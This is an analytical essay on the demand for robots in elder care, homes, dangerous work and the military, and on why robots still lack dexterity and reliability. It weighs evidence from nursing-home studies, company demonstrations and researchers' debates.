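A firm considering a robot mostly compares hourly costs. Households and governments have reasons that a wage comparison leaves out. An old man may need help getting out of bed, and a general may worry about a rival's drones. But people who want help won't necessarily buy a robot. Need is the amount of help that would make people better off. Willingness to pay is how much they, or a government on their behalf, will spend on it. Willingness to accept a machine is whether they would let a robot do the job, even at a good price. A frail widow on a small pension might need ten hours of help a day, be able to afford one, and refuse to let a machine wash her. A forecast that counted all ten hours as demand for robots would be far too high.

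### Care for ageing populations

In Japan, people aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of the population in 2024, and official estimates put the shortage of care workers at 570,000 by 2040, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a forecast that South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elderly-care jobs by 2028. China's population is younger, but the 15.6% who were 65 or over at the end of 2024 amounted to about 220 million people.

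Willingness to pay for care robots is much weaker. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The government fixes the price of publicly insured care, so a nursing home with a long waiting list can't charge more to raise wages or buy robots. A care worker costs roughly $10 an hour, so a robot that costs $15 an hour is a bad purchase unless the home can't find anyone for the night shift. This is why Japanese prefectures began subsidising care robots in 2015, typically covering half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per machine.

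Whether people accept robots depends on the task. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people. Lifting is an obvious first use, since 14.3% of Japanese care workers who quit named lower back pain as a reason. But *Resistance to ICT and Robotic Technologies Among Care Workers* (Oh, 2026) reports that many care workers in Japan have hesitant or negative feelings about the technology as a whole.

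### What robots have done in nursing homes

Most of the useful evidence comes from Japan, where many "care robots" are simple devices rather than humanoids. Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017 and found that 26% had a robot of some kind. The most common type, in 14.9% of homes, was a monitoring robot, which detects that a resident has left the bed or fallen and alerts the staff. Transfer aids, found in 7.7% of homes, help a worker move someone from bed to wheelchair, and the worker wears some of them.

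A direct comparison of homes with and without robots would be misleading, because large and well-managed homes are more likely to buy them. The researchers therefore used the subsidies as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes whether a home has robots but should have no other effect on its staffing. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per nursing home and others planned none, apparently for administrative reasons. If homes in the generous prefectures also have more staff, the robots are a plausible cause. In its simplest form the calculation is

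effect of robots = (change in staffing per planned robot) / (change in adoption per planned robot)

One extra planned robot per care home raised the chance of adoption by about 43 percentage points. Adopting robots led to an estimated 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. Managers of care homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem.

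The direction of this result is believable, but the size is not. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about a dozen extra people, apparently because of a few machines subsidized at around $1,000 each. Dividing by 0.43 more than doubles any error from other differences between prefectures. The survey also did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff.

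*Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses a lottery. In 2021 one metropolitan prefecture had too many applicants for its robot subsidy and drew lots among 200 facilities, of which 72 won and 128 lost. Relative to the year before, the winners then had about 1.1 fewer care workers than the losers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 fewer to almost no change. The gap shrank over the next two years. The share of part-time staff fell slightly more among the winners, the opposite of what the subsidy study would suggest. Winning is also only a proxy for using a robot, since some winners might not buy one and some losers might. Still, evidence from random selection deserves more weight than differences between prefectures, and the safest reading of both studies is that these robots have changed staff numbers very little.

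The effects on residents look more encouraging, though the evidence is only correlational. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* and found that homes with more robots restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores bedridden people develop when nobody turns them. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) puts the drop in pressure ulcers at 26%. A likely reason for the lower use of restraints is that staff who get an alert when a resident stands up have less need to tie that person down. However, the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute adds that mobility robots, which help residents move around, were associated with more falls. People who walk more have more chances to fall, and some residents might accept that risk to be able to move around.

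Researchers have tested companion robots in randomised trials. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested a robotic baby seal that moves its head and flippers when someone strokes or talks to it. Six Japanese group homes for people with dementia were randomly assigned to put the seal on a common-room table for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Staff announced the seal and then mostly did not intervene. Among the 85 residents in the final analysis, the burden that staff reported fell by 3.3 points more in the three-times-a-week group than in the once-a-week group, on a scale from 0 to 60. Residents' symptoms also seemed to improve more in the three-times-a-week group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

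The trial has serious weaknesses. No group went without the seal, and the care workers who filled in the questionnaires could see how often it came. The two groups also started with different burden scores, 5.8 and 9.5 points, and the pandemic ended the trial well short of the planned 147 residents. Still, the trial suggests that a toy-like machine can give tired staff some relief, which is useful but far short of replacing them.

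About half of the Japanese facilities with robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively, according to *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*. One reason may be that the equipment takes time to learn and use. In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, a small study of 22 care staff with an average age of 62, the robots slowed patient transfers, although the staff got quicker with practice. Nursing assistants interviewed for *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* complained that they had no time to learn new technology. If a lift adds two minutes to each transfer, staff probably won't use it on a busy morning, even if it spares their backs.

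### Housework, and the robots on sale

Almost every household would like to do less housework. American adults spend an average of about two hours a day on cooking, cleaning, gardening and household paperwork. Makers already sell tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners a year, which shows that people will accept a robot for a single chore. A machine that can do several chores costs much more. Roborock's Saros Z70, a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm, went on sale in 2025 at about $2,600. The arm can pick up a sock but can't lift more than 300 grams.

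The best-known humanoid for the home is 1X's Neo, which costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X began taking orders in October 2025, for delivery in the United States from 2026. The monthly fee is about what a cleaner at $40 an hour would charge for three hours a week, so the natural customers are households that already pay for a cleaner or would like to.

At launch 1X promised that Neo would open doors, fetch objects and switch off lights by itself. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo that October, a person controlled it for every chore. It took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X can't sustain this much teleoperation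 at the advertised price of $499 a month. If an operator costs $20 an hour, that pays for about 25 hours and leaves nothing for the robot. 1X needs the sessions mainly as training data, and its chief executive has openly said that early customers trade some privacy for a better product.

Remote operation creates a privacy problem because it lets a stranger see inside the home. 1X says that operators can connect only with the owner's approval, that owners can mark rooms as off limits, and that the software can blur people. These protections are sensible for washing dishes but would work badly for personal care, since an operator can't safely help someone out of a bath if the software blurs that person. Recordings can also leak after the session ends. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers who labelled images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some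 of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet.

People seem to care a lot about who receives the data, which is a problem for any company that improves its robots by recording customers. In a Japanese survey of older adults, families, caregivers and developers, about 80% of users would share data such as voice recordings and vital signs with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robot companies, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*.

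Teleoperation could also let people do housework and care work from another country. Eggleston and colleagues call care work virtually impossible to offshore, because someone has to be in the room, but a teleoperated robot could be there in the worker's place. Workers in Manila already take control of shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo convenience stores when the software fails. A similar arrangement could let a carer in the Philippines look after someone in Japan without a visa, presumably for a Filipino wage.

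### Robot nannies and the preference for people

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, disputes the common expectation that some jobs will stay human because customers will insist on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he takes the usual example, childcare, and imagines a mature robot that is better than a human at everything parents want from a nanny. It would be available day and night, be funnier than the best human nanny, understand the child better, and have learned from millions of other children. It could give expert medical help in an emergency and wouldn't get lazy when the parents were out of sight. Parents could also adjust how strongly the child bonds with it.

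Shulman also argues that human care would cost too much. If incomes are roughly equal, hiring someone for an hour costs about what one earns in an hour. A parent who insisted on round-the-clock human care would have to work all day and night, perhaps looking after another family's child, to pay for worse care than the robot offers for almost nothing. Most people wouldn't choose that. Shulman compares it to billionaires taking turns waiting at each other's tables, which they could easily arrange but don't.

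Shulman's argument works well against the claim that nobody would ever use a robot nanny, but it is less convincing as a prediction that human care will disappear. Shulman stipulates that the robot never harms the child, but parents would have to come to believe this, and a single widely reported death could delay that for years. The cost argument also depends on equal incomes, and in an unequal world rich families can go on hiring poor people as cheaply as they do now. For some people, the point of care is that another person chose to be there, as when a daughter visits her father in a nursing home, and no improvement in the robot's performance can supply that.

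For most old people in Japan, the realistic alternative to a robot at three in the morning is a long wait for an overworked nurse. People probably prefer human care most strongly when they can count on getting it. Some residents may even prefer a machine for the most embarrassing tasks, but the surveys of nursing staff can't settle this because they covered carers, not residents.

### Dangerous work

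People broadly accept robots for dangerous jobs, such as work inside a damaged nuclear reactor. The United States had 5,283 fatal work injuries in 2023, but the value of the safety gain from robots depends heavily on the job. American loggers died at a rate of about 99 per 100,000 full-time workers that year, compared with 3.5 for all workers. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, taking one logger out of danger is worth about $13,000 a year, which would pay for a good part of a robot. For an average worker, the gain is about $460 a year, not much more than the cost of a humanoid's electricity.

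Dangerous work creates more demand for robots than for autonomy, because remote control is often enough to keep people safe. In 2024, operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan used a remote-controlled device to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel while staying away from the radiation. Robots need AI to work on their own where radio links fail, as they often do deep in mines and on battlefields with heavy jamming.

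### Cheap labour and material comfort

A much broader hope is that robots could make almost everyone rich. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, says that cheap and abundant physical labour would help end hunger and disease and give everyone a level of comfort that only the very wealthiest have today. Robots would do this by making goods and services cheaper to produce. For example, if refitting a bathroom takes 100 hours of work at $40 an hour and $4,000 of materials, it costs $8,000. Robots working at $1 an hour would cut the labour cost from $4,000 to $100. The materials would get cheaper too, because robots would also work in the quarry, the tile factory and the lorry. Eventually the price would depend mostly on energy, raw materials and land.

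Energy leaves a lot of room for growth. Shulman calculates that capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. That could run 10,000 robots per person if each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Land in popular places would stay scarce. Robots can build a fine house in the countryside, but they can't add plots next to a famous park, so people who want to live there will still have to outbid each other.

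Deciding who gets the goods is the harder problem, so universal comfort depends at least as much on politics as on robots. Hungry people need food but can't pay for it, and in a fully automated economy most people couldn't earn wages either. Shulman argues that governments already redistribute a large share of output, so if output rises a hundredfold, the same share would make everyone far richer than today. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that a government may stop sharing if it no longer needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Shulman expects democracies to redistribute even more than they do now but is less confident about dictatorships.

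### Industrial policy in China and the United States

China's government has made embodied AI an explicit goal. Its annual work report named embodied AI for the first time in March 2025, as an industry of the future. That month the state planning agency announced a venture fund meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan (some $138 billion) over 20 years for embodied AI and other advanced technologies. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan put embodied AI on a short list with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. China has clear reasons to want robots, because its working-age population is shrinking while its elderly population grows, and its factories already make most of the motors, batteries and sensors that a robot needs. In June 2025 two ministries launched a pilot scheme for elderly-care robots, which requires each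 project to test its machines for at least six months in homes or care institutions.

Supply has responded faster than demand. By November 2025 China's planning agency was warning that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with near-identical products. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), Zhan Kun, who runs the supply chain at the robot maker Agibot, claims an "absolute global advantage" for China in manufacturing, but says the main obstacle to wide commercial use is finding enough jobs in which the robots pay for themselves. A state can subsidise production and buy some of the robots, but it can't easily create commercial demand for them.

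The American response in 2025 relied more on trade and defence policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in robotics and told the Commerce Department to bring companies and officials together to identify weak points in the supply chain for robots and drones. In September the department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which is the legal step before tariffs. Tariffs would protect American robot makers but raise costs for the American factories that buy robots, including factories the government wants to bring back from abroad. They would also make imported parts more expensive for the robot makers, unless the government exempted those parts.

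### Military demand and the decisive lead

Unlike most customers, armies will pay a great deal for a machine that is only slightly better, and can accept losing most of the machines they send out. Ukraine made around 2 million drones in 2024, and in December of that year one of its brigades attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. People controlled most of these machines remotely. Jamming the radio links creates the demand for AI, because a drone that can recognise its target can fly the last stretch without one.

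Military orders can also pay for early production, when each unit costs the most. A Pentagon programme announced in December 2025 set aside about $1 billion for several hundred thousand small attack drones, with the target price per drone falling from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grow. The drones' motors, batteries and cameras are much like those in civilian robots. In 2022 six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, but the pledge does not bind their governments or many of their competitors.

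Forethought goes further and argues that the country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. This would require an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. The size of the advantage depends on how long a lead lasts compared with the robot doubling time, the time in which the number of robots and other actuators doubles:

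advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a country only 1.26 times as many robots as an otherwise equal rival. If robots built robots and their number doubled every year, the same lead would give it four times as many, or 16 times as many if they doubled every six months. So the argument for getting ahead early is weak for today's robot industry and becomes strong only if growth gets much faster. Even then, 16 times as many robots might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike. A rival that saw the gap opening could also steal the designs, sabotage the factories or attack before it fell too far behind, so the race could be dangerous well before any country had a decisive lead.

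### Would the public stop it?

People might refuse robots because they threaten jobs, record people in their homes and will sometimes injure someone. Voters have blocked useful technologies before. Wiblin compares robots to nuclear power, which Germany and Japan turned against after the Fukushima accident even though coal kills far more people through air pollution. Wiblin adds that people want more safety as they get richer, so an economic boom could itself increase the pressure to slow down.

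Shulman replies that nuclear power was easy to give up because it offered only somewhat cheaper electricity, and no country lost a war for lack of it. A robot economy would offer enormous gains to any place that allowed it, such as the United Arab Emirates, and voters elsewhere would watch incomes there multiply. Military rivalry would also push countries to adopt robots. Shulman accepts that the great powers could slow this considerably, but only if they all agreed to.

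This reply is much stronger for factories and armies than for homes. Banning robot nannies would not put a country at a disadvantage, military or otherwise, to neighbours that allowed them. Public resistance could therefore keep robots out of nurseries and bathrooms for a long time but do little to keep them out of weapons plants, where the public has less say and seldom sees them at work.

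## Why robots still lack general skill: hands, data and reliability

For now, robots are kept out of jobs such as nannying and plumbing far more by lack of skill than by public resistance. No robot on sale at any price can do either job. Other AI systems now do research mathematics, which very few people can do, but robots still lack general skill at physical tasks that almost anyone can do, such as loading a dishwasher.

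### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing how much work the brain does. Abstract reasoning is recent and we are bad at it, so it feels hard.

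Much of the paradox no longer holds. Software recognises everyday objects well, and robots can get around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of robots' abilities for Epoch AI, found that navigation was the most mature. Robots already deliver food, inspect underwater pipes and drive mining trucks. Small errors matter less in navigation, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Even dancing is fairly easy for a robot because, as Lee says in the debate with Cotra, it is "just physics", but picking something up without crushing it is much harder.

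The remaining part of the paradox is mostly about touching things. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel is hard to fold because it has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip, and if one finger slips slightly, the cloth can bunch up or fall.

Data offers another explanation of the paradox, and I think a better one than evolution for what has happened since 1988.

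People have written down proofs and arguments for centuries, and a written proof contains nearly everything needed to check it, but nobody writes down how hard to squeeze a tomato. A computer can also check a proof in seconds, so an AI can practise mathematics millions of times, whereas a robot learning to fold a towel needs someone to crumple it again after every attempt. On this view, the paradox could disappear once developers have enough recordings of physical tasks and robots have had enough practice.

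That would mean the problem is the software and its training. Alternatively, robots' bodies may be too crude for any software to use well. Cotra leans towards software and training as the bigger limit. Lee doubts that today's hands and joints are anywhere near good enough.

### What a hand senses

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case that the body matters in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and pick up shape and texture. Others detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Deeper receptors register how the skin stretches, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure length and force.

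Brooks illustrates how much touch matters with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another one the right way round. Her brain was unaffected, so the delay came entirely from the missing sensation. But she did light the match, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. The videos show one person doing one task, and they fit the view that poor touch makes a robot slow at least as well as the view that it makes a robot useless.

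Brooks mainly argues that companies training humanoids on video of human hands are collecting the wrong data. Neural networks learned to handle speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit all three. Engineers also prepared the signals before any learning began. Speech systems, for example, typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Touch has no such history, and nobody has a standard way to capture what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Brooks concludes that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

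The claim about missing recordings is hard to dispute, but the one about prepared signals is weaker, because many newer image models work well with much less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes. A network might also learn to interpret raw touch readings if someone collected enough of them. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids.

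Some researchers are trying to collect the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some force at the joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact.

### Other sensors and simpler hands

One reply to Brooks is that a robot needs only enough information to do the job, which doesn't have to come from humanlike touch. Collier, who moderates the debate between Cotra and Lee, compares this to driverless cars, whose cameras can't do everything an eye does but are supplemented by radar and lidar (distance measurement with laser pulses). A robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Figure AI has put touch sensors in its robot's hands and cameras in its palms. *Introducing Helix 02* credits these with letting the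 robot pick out single pills and push precise volumes from a syringe, though these are the company's claims about its own demonstrations.

Better sensing could also make the rest of the hand easier to build. The Robot Report argues that engineers can then use less precise actuators and parts with looser tolerances. A hand that can feel a key scraping the edge of a lock can correct its position, so it doesn't have to be in exactly the right place from the start.

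Another approach is to use simpler hands. Engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, two flat fingers that open and close, in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the most common robot hand. Suction cups are the other common type, and online retailers now ship goods in soft packages partly because suction cups grip them well. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. It alerts a person when it can't handle an item.

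A warehouse owner can choose the packaging and shelves, so crude hands may be enough there, but a household robot has to handle shirt buttons and jar lids as they are. Simple hands can still do some delicate work. Physical Intelligence got a robot to put a key in a lock and turn it without any force sensing, at about a fifth of human speed. Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained the robot on those particular locks, so the result shows that the movement is possible without force sensing, but not that the robot could open an unfamiliar lock.

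### Tesla's trouble with Optimus

Tesla's difficulties with its Optimus robot are informative because it has more money and manufacturing experience than most humanoid makers. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, Elon Musk said Optimus still needed work on its AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. An Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears that might not last. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's explanation that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot can't heal the way human skin does.

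*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises an earlier report by The Information, which described fragile hands, parts that didn't line up on the assembly line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at volume. Lambert adds that the robots in Tesla's factories work in supervised areas on tasks programmed in advance. Tesla uses most of the others for testing, training and data collection.

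Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. A simple calculation shows why this makes durability so hard. Suppose that each part fails at random once in 1,000 years of running, and that any failure stops the robot:

time between breakdowns = 1,000 years / 10,000 parts = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Real parts vary in reliability, since a finger gear takes a load every few seconds and a bracket may never fail. But the example shows that a robot can break down every month even when almost every part is very reliable. A maker can respond by using fewer moving parts, which is another argument for grippers, or by making the hand quick to replace.

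Tesla attributes the difficulty to more than the robot's body. Musk said the company was still working through problems with the AI's architecture, and that it lacks a fleet of robots gathering data the way its cars do.

### How robots learn

Developers have four main ways to teach a robot, and they usually combine them.

In learning from demonstration, a network imitates recordings of people controlling a robot remotely, often hundreds of repeats of a task that lasts 10 to 30 seconds. These recordings are the cleanest data because they include the exact joint movements, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe and reached 70% success. A messier version took 3,000 demonstrations and reached 40%.

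The operator's abilities also limit what the robot can learn. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, points out that operators usually get no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and are precise to perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for handling towels and T-shirts, which may be one reason robot companies so often demonstrate their robots doing laundry.

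**Human video.** Recording people at work is much cheaper because it doesn't need a robot. But video doesn't show how a robot's joints should move or how much force to use. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether it is squeezing gently or about to break the shell. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone, but that task involves hardly any touching. For handling objects, developers generally still mix video with teleoperation data, according to Michael's essay on how general-purpose AI could speed up robotics.

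**Simulation.** A robot can practise thousands of times faster in a simulated world than in a real one, without breaking anything. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* describes how Figure AI used simulation to train the controller that keeps its humanoid balanced, guided by more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Simulation works well for walking because the physics of rigid legs on a hard floor is fairly simple. Friction, soft materials and fingertips are harder to simulate, so a grip that works in simulation may fail on a real wet glass. The University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* argues that robots need to explore the world physically to learn as people do.

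In **reinforcement learning**, a robot tries a task, gets a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. This can make it better than its human teachers, which imitation alone seldom does. The method is slow on real robots because someone or something has to reset the scene and judge each attempt. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Tesla plans to combine methods by having its robots learn first from human data and then practise in simulation and in the real world. It intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this practice.

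If 10,000 robots each practised for 20 hours a day, they would produce 73 million hours of experience in a year. If they wore out after a month, they would produce only 6 million hours before Tesla had to repair or replace them. Hardware that wears out quickly therefore makes it harder to train good software, so the two problems are less separate than the debate suggests.

### Plenty of computing, too little data

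Epoch AI found that training the largest models for robotic manipulation typically takes about 1% as much computing as training frontier AI models in other fields. The gap between individual models can be far larger. Epoch AI estimates that the language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, roughly 8,000 times as many as the 6 × 10²² or so for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

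Robot developers could evidently buy more computing if they expected it to help. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they lack the data to make it worthwhile, and Coefficient Giving agrees that data appears to be the binding constraint. A network soon stops learning anything new from repeated passes over the same few thousand demonstrations. Robot companies have also had smaller budgets and wanted small models that respond quickly, which could also explain it.

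Epoch AI's figures stop in mid-2025, and spending has grown since. Figure AI has committed $3.5 billion to computing for its Helix models, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The company's dataset of human behaviour, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as if 2,100 people were recording around the clock. That adds up to about 18 million hours a year. If the data shortage is simply a shortage of hours, it may not last much longer, but more video won't supply the touch data that Brooks says is missing.

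Better general-purpose AI has helped robots less than one might expect. Michael says robot models often use small, older networks for language and vision, which are already good enough to find a cup on a table. A better chatbot could describe the cup more fully, but that wouldn't help the robot pick it up. Michael thinks this could change suddenly if a very capable AI learned to build realistic simulations, or to work out the missing forces and movements from existing video. Robotics could then improve much faster than its own trends suggest. But he concedes that AI coding agents have not dramatically sped up robotics so far, which may mean that robots can't improve without more real-world data.

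### How well robots did in 2026

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review is useful because they don't sell robots and judged every company by the same criteria. However, most of the success rates come from the companies themselves, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists.

| Task | Developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Amazon and others | over 99% | similar |
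| Folding napkins for 24 hours | DYNA Robotics | 99.4% | about 60% |
| Turning and moving parcels | Figure AI | about 95% | about 25% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | about 20% for simple items |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | 10% or less |
| "Robot Olympics" chores | Physical Intelligence | about 52% on average | about 20% for turning a key |

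Holson proposed the Olympics, a set of everyday challenges such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. The success rates fall as the objects get more varied and the movements more delicate. DYNA's robots have folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers, but towels vary little.

Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with objects, places and tasks that were not in the training data. Most demonstrations don't test it. In one academic study, a cable-insertion system succeeded every time with four types of rigid connector, at 27 seconds each, but nobody has shown a robot connecting all the cables inside a cramped computer case. Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model, fine-tuned for each task, with models trained on single tasks. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, the broad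 model did as well or better on nearly every task.

Figure AI ran the largest recent test of whether robots' skills transfer to new homes. In September 2026 the company sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that they had never entered, to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The rules were strict, according to 腾讯科技. For instance, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to get any credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The robots had practised all three jobs elsewhere, but not with these objects or in these rooms.

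Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in what 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes as a blind evaluation. A second model with the same architecture and task-specific training, but without the initial training on Index, succeeded 9% of the time. Both ran on the same hardware, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the weaker model started from random numbers, whereas developers normally start from a network that already understands images and text, as Figure AI did with its previous model. The test therefore shows that human-behaviour data is much better than no broad training, but not how much better it is than the usual training on images and text. Figure AI also ran the test itself. Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company nonetheless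 cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

Helix 2.5's 56% on three chores it had practised is also well short of what some people in the field hoped for. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought robots could reach human speed and 90% reliability across general real-world manipulation by the end of 2026.

### Why 99% is not enough

Long jobs make small error rates much more serious. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is

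P(finish) = pⁿ

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The middle column below uses 61 steps because Figure AI has shown a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 61 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 54% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
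| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99% |

A robot that gets each action right 99% of the time would finish the dishwasher task about half the time, so a company could film a perfect run on the second or third attempt. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure AI gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the video took.

The formula also makes Helix 2.5 look better. If the robot tidied living rooms at its overall rate of 56%, and every failure came from mishandling one of 14 toys, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. A robot can score poorly on a long job even if it handles each object fairly well.

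Real robots can do better than the formula predicts, because they can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. Suppose half of all failures leave things as they were, as when a sock slips from the gripper, and the robot can retry those steps once. Success per step then rises from 99% to about 99.5%, and the 100-step job succeeds 60% of the time instead of 37%. If the robot could retry every failure once, it would finish the job 99% of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes may help more than learning to avoid them, but it won't help with failures that can't be undone, such as a broken glass or overcooked pasta.

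High reliability also takes a long time to prove. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A company that wants to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 needs about 3,000 successes in a row, and more if it changes the software halfway through. Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

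### What would settle the question

Cotra compares robots with driverless cars. People had driven cars for a century, so everyone knew that the car itself was good enough and only the driver needed replacing. Nobody has shown that a person controlling a current humanoid could do most physical jobs with it.

Researchers could test this directly. They would choose a wide range of jobs, including ones that depend on touch, and measure how many units of acceptable work three workers complete in an hour: a person using their own hands, a practised person teleoperating a robot, and an AI controlling the same robot. Then

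loss from the body = own hands − teleoperated robot

loss from the brain = teleoperated robot − AI-controlled robot

If a person packs 60 boxes an hour by hand and 50 by controlling the robot, while the AI packs 15 with the same robot, the main problem is the AI. If the person packs only 20 through the robot, that suggests the robot's body is the main problem, but a slow or clumsy control system could also explain the low score. The test is therefore much more convincing when the operator does well.

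Robots' brains probably now limit which jobs they can finish in unfamiliar places, while their bodies limit how fast they work, how delicate the work can be and how long they last. 1X's Neo took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher even with a person controlling it, and π0.7 has already matched expert operators' first attempts at folding a T-shirt on an unfamiliar robot. In both cases, a better brain might not have helped much without a better body or better controls. But an operator could surely put 14 toys in a basket in a strange living room almost every time, however slowly, and Helix 2.5 often failed at jobs like that.

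A second experiment would test Brooks's argument about touch. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same robot and the same demonstrations, give touch readings to only one, and then compare them on unfamiliar buttons, keys and jar lids. If both did equally well, touch would matter much less than Brooks thinks. If the copy with touch did far better, collecting more video would be a poor investment.

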